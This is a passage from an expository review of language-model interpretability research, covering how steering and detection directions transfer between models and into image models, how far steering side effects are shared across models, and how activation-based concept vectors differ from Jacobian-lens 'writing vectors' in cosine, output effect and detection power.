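Sadeghi and Becker used separately fitted maps to carry directions from one model to another. Directions used for detection kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance in the new model. Directions used for steering kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairings, but nine of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand, so the difference is only a tendency.

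### From words to images

Rotated word vectors also work in some image models. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between two words' vectors, such as "elephant" minus "dog", from language models and added it to the image data inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for its own vectors. In the image generator SDXL, rotated vectors produced the new object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its own. Both models had learned from images paired with text, so the researchers also tested image classifiers trained only on pictures and class numbers, where the vectors transferred partially. A rotated word vector multiplied the intended class's odds against a typical other class by about 20, but on the logit scale this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. From classifier to language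 model, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the gain also went to closely related classes, and the intended class rose more than all of its closest relatives in 47% of tests, against 29% expected by chance. The best linear map did only slightly better, with 27% and 23%, so restricting the map to a rotation doesn't cause most of the shortfall.

### Do models share the overlaps between unrelated words?

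These experiments carry vectors from one model to another, whereas Gong and colleagues based their claim of transfer on vectors computed inside the larger models. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models arrange words in similar ways. But the correlation of 0.78 compares two pushes inside the same receiver, so it doesn't show whether two models have the same side effects. To test that, we have to steer each model with its own vectors and compare the results.

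Murphy and Brostow did this for 115 pairings of models from different families. The side effects of J-lens vectors correlated at 0.44–0.51, depending on the layer, and those of activation-based vectors at 0.62–0.68. So models share a good part of their side effects, but the other words that rise will often differ between two models steered toward the same word.

This is roughly what we would expect from the other results. The cosines between words in one model correlate at 0.76 with those in another, and each model's side effects correlate at 0.70 with its own Gram matrix. If the errors were independent, the side effects of two models would correlate at about 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.70 = 0.37. The measured values are a little higher, so models may also share some of the effects that the first-order prediction misses.

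None of these figures separates related word pairs from unrelated ones. Steering toward "dog" should make "puppy" more likely in any competent model. Pairs like this could produce a high correlation between models even if the overlaps between unrelated words were random in each model.

In a more direct control, the researchers removed whatever they could explain by how often words occur together in Wikipedia text and by GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector learned from such counts. The CKA score between models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. This weakens the explanation that models agree just because the same words appear together in their training text, but doesn't rule it out. The counts came from 100 million tokens, a tiny sample compared with the models' training text, and two words can be related in ways that neither measure captures.

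A direct test would choose pairs of words that have unrelated meanings and rarely occur together, and compare only their inner products across models. But it would still test words, while Gong and colleagues' odd pairs, such as Beethoven and frustration, are pairs of SAE features.

### Concept vectors and writing vectors

Researchers often build a steering vector for a concept from activations and assume that it will make the model write about that concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* compares such concept vectors with what it calls writing vectors, which are J-lens vectors scaled to length 1. Each concept vector is the average activation at the end of 35–90 short texts about the concept, minus the average over all concepts. The paper covers 48 emotions and 136 mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

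The two kinds of vector for the same concept were nearly at right angles. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between them was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09.

A small cosine can still be informative if it is larger than the cosines with other words. The paper therefore took 12 concepts at a time and checked how often a concept vector was closest to its own writing vector. Among concepts with single-token names, this happened for 75–78% of emotions and 28–36% of mathematical concepts, depending on the model, compared with about 8% for guessing.

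The paper compares the vectors' effects on the output by adding each one while the model reads fixed texts, then ranking all tokens by how much they rose. The table shows the median rank of the concept's name, or of its first token if the name is more than one token long. The ranges cover two steering strengths.

| Vector added | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
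| Writing vector, any group | 1 | 1 |
| Concept vector, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Concept vector, math concepts named by a common word ("ring", "field") | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Concept vector, other math concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000, so the concept vectors in the last row were not much better at promoting the name.

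The cosine between the concept vector and the writing vector explains much of this. Adding a concept vector of length 1 moves the state along the writing vector by only that cosine. If the cosine is 0.02, the push has to be 50 times as strong as one along the writing vector to raise the name by the same amount, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. Across 48 mathematical concepts, a higher cosine went with a better rank, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 in absolute value.

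The comparison is less certain for mathematics than for emotions, because only 15 of the 136 mathematical names are single tokens. For a name like "metric space", the writing vector covers only the first token. The gap between emotions and mathematics remained when the comparison was limited to single-token names.

The two kinds of vector can differ so much because one measures the effect of a push and the other measures differences between states. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that the average effect of a push along some direction is the product of three quantities: its average size, its consistency across later positions and its consistency across texts. Suppose a push changes the final state by (3, 0) in one text and (0, 3) in another. The average size is 3, but the average change is (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of only about 2.1. The product doesn't depend on how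 much ordinary states vary along the direction. A direction can therefore affect the output strongly and consistently even if states barely vary along it, and a vector built from differences between states can miss it.

The paper suggests that the texts may also help explain why emotion vectors are better at producing their names, but it didn't test this directly. The tone of an emotional text affects many of the words likely to come next, while a mathematical text often continues with a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever the concept is.

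Sadeghi and Becker found a related difference between detecting and steering in three chat models. They compared a range of directions, from the plain difference between average activations to a version adjusted for how much the activations vary within each group. To make the comparison fair, they had each push change predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detecting was.

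Writing vectors are weak detectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tested whether the writing vector could signal a concept before the 7-billion-parameter model first named it in a step-by-step math solution. The vector distinguished the point 64 tokens before the naming from earlier points in the same solution with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The logit lens scored 0.55 and the preceding words scored 0.53.

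Removing a writing vector while the model wrote new tokens made the model 33–41 percentage points less likely to use the word than removing a different concept's vector did. Removing it only from the text up to 64 tokens before the word made almost no difference. The new text stayed coherent and still expressed the idea without using the word.
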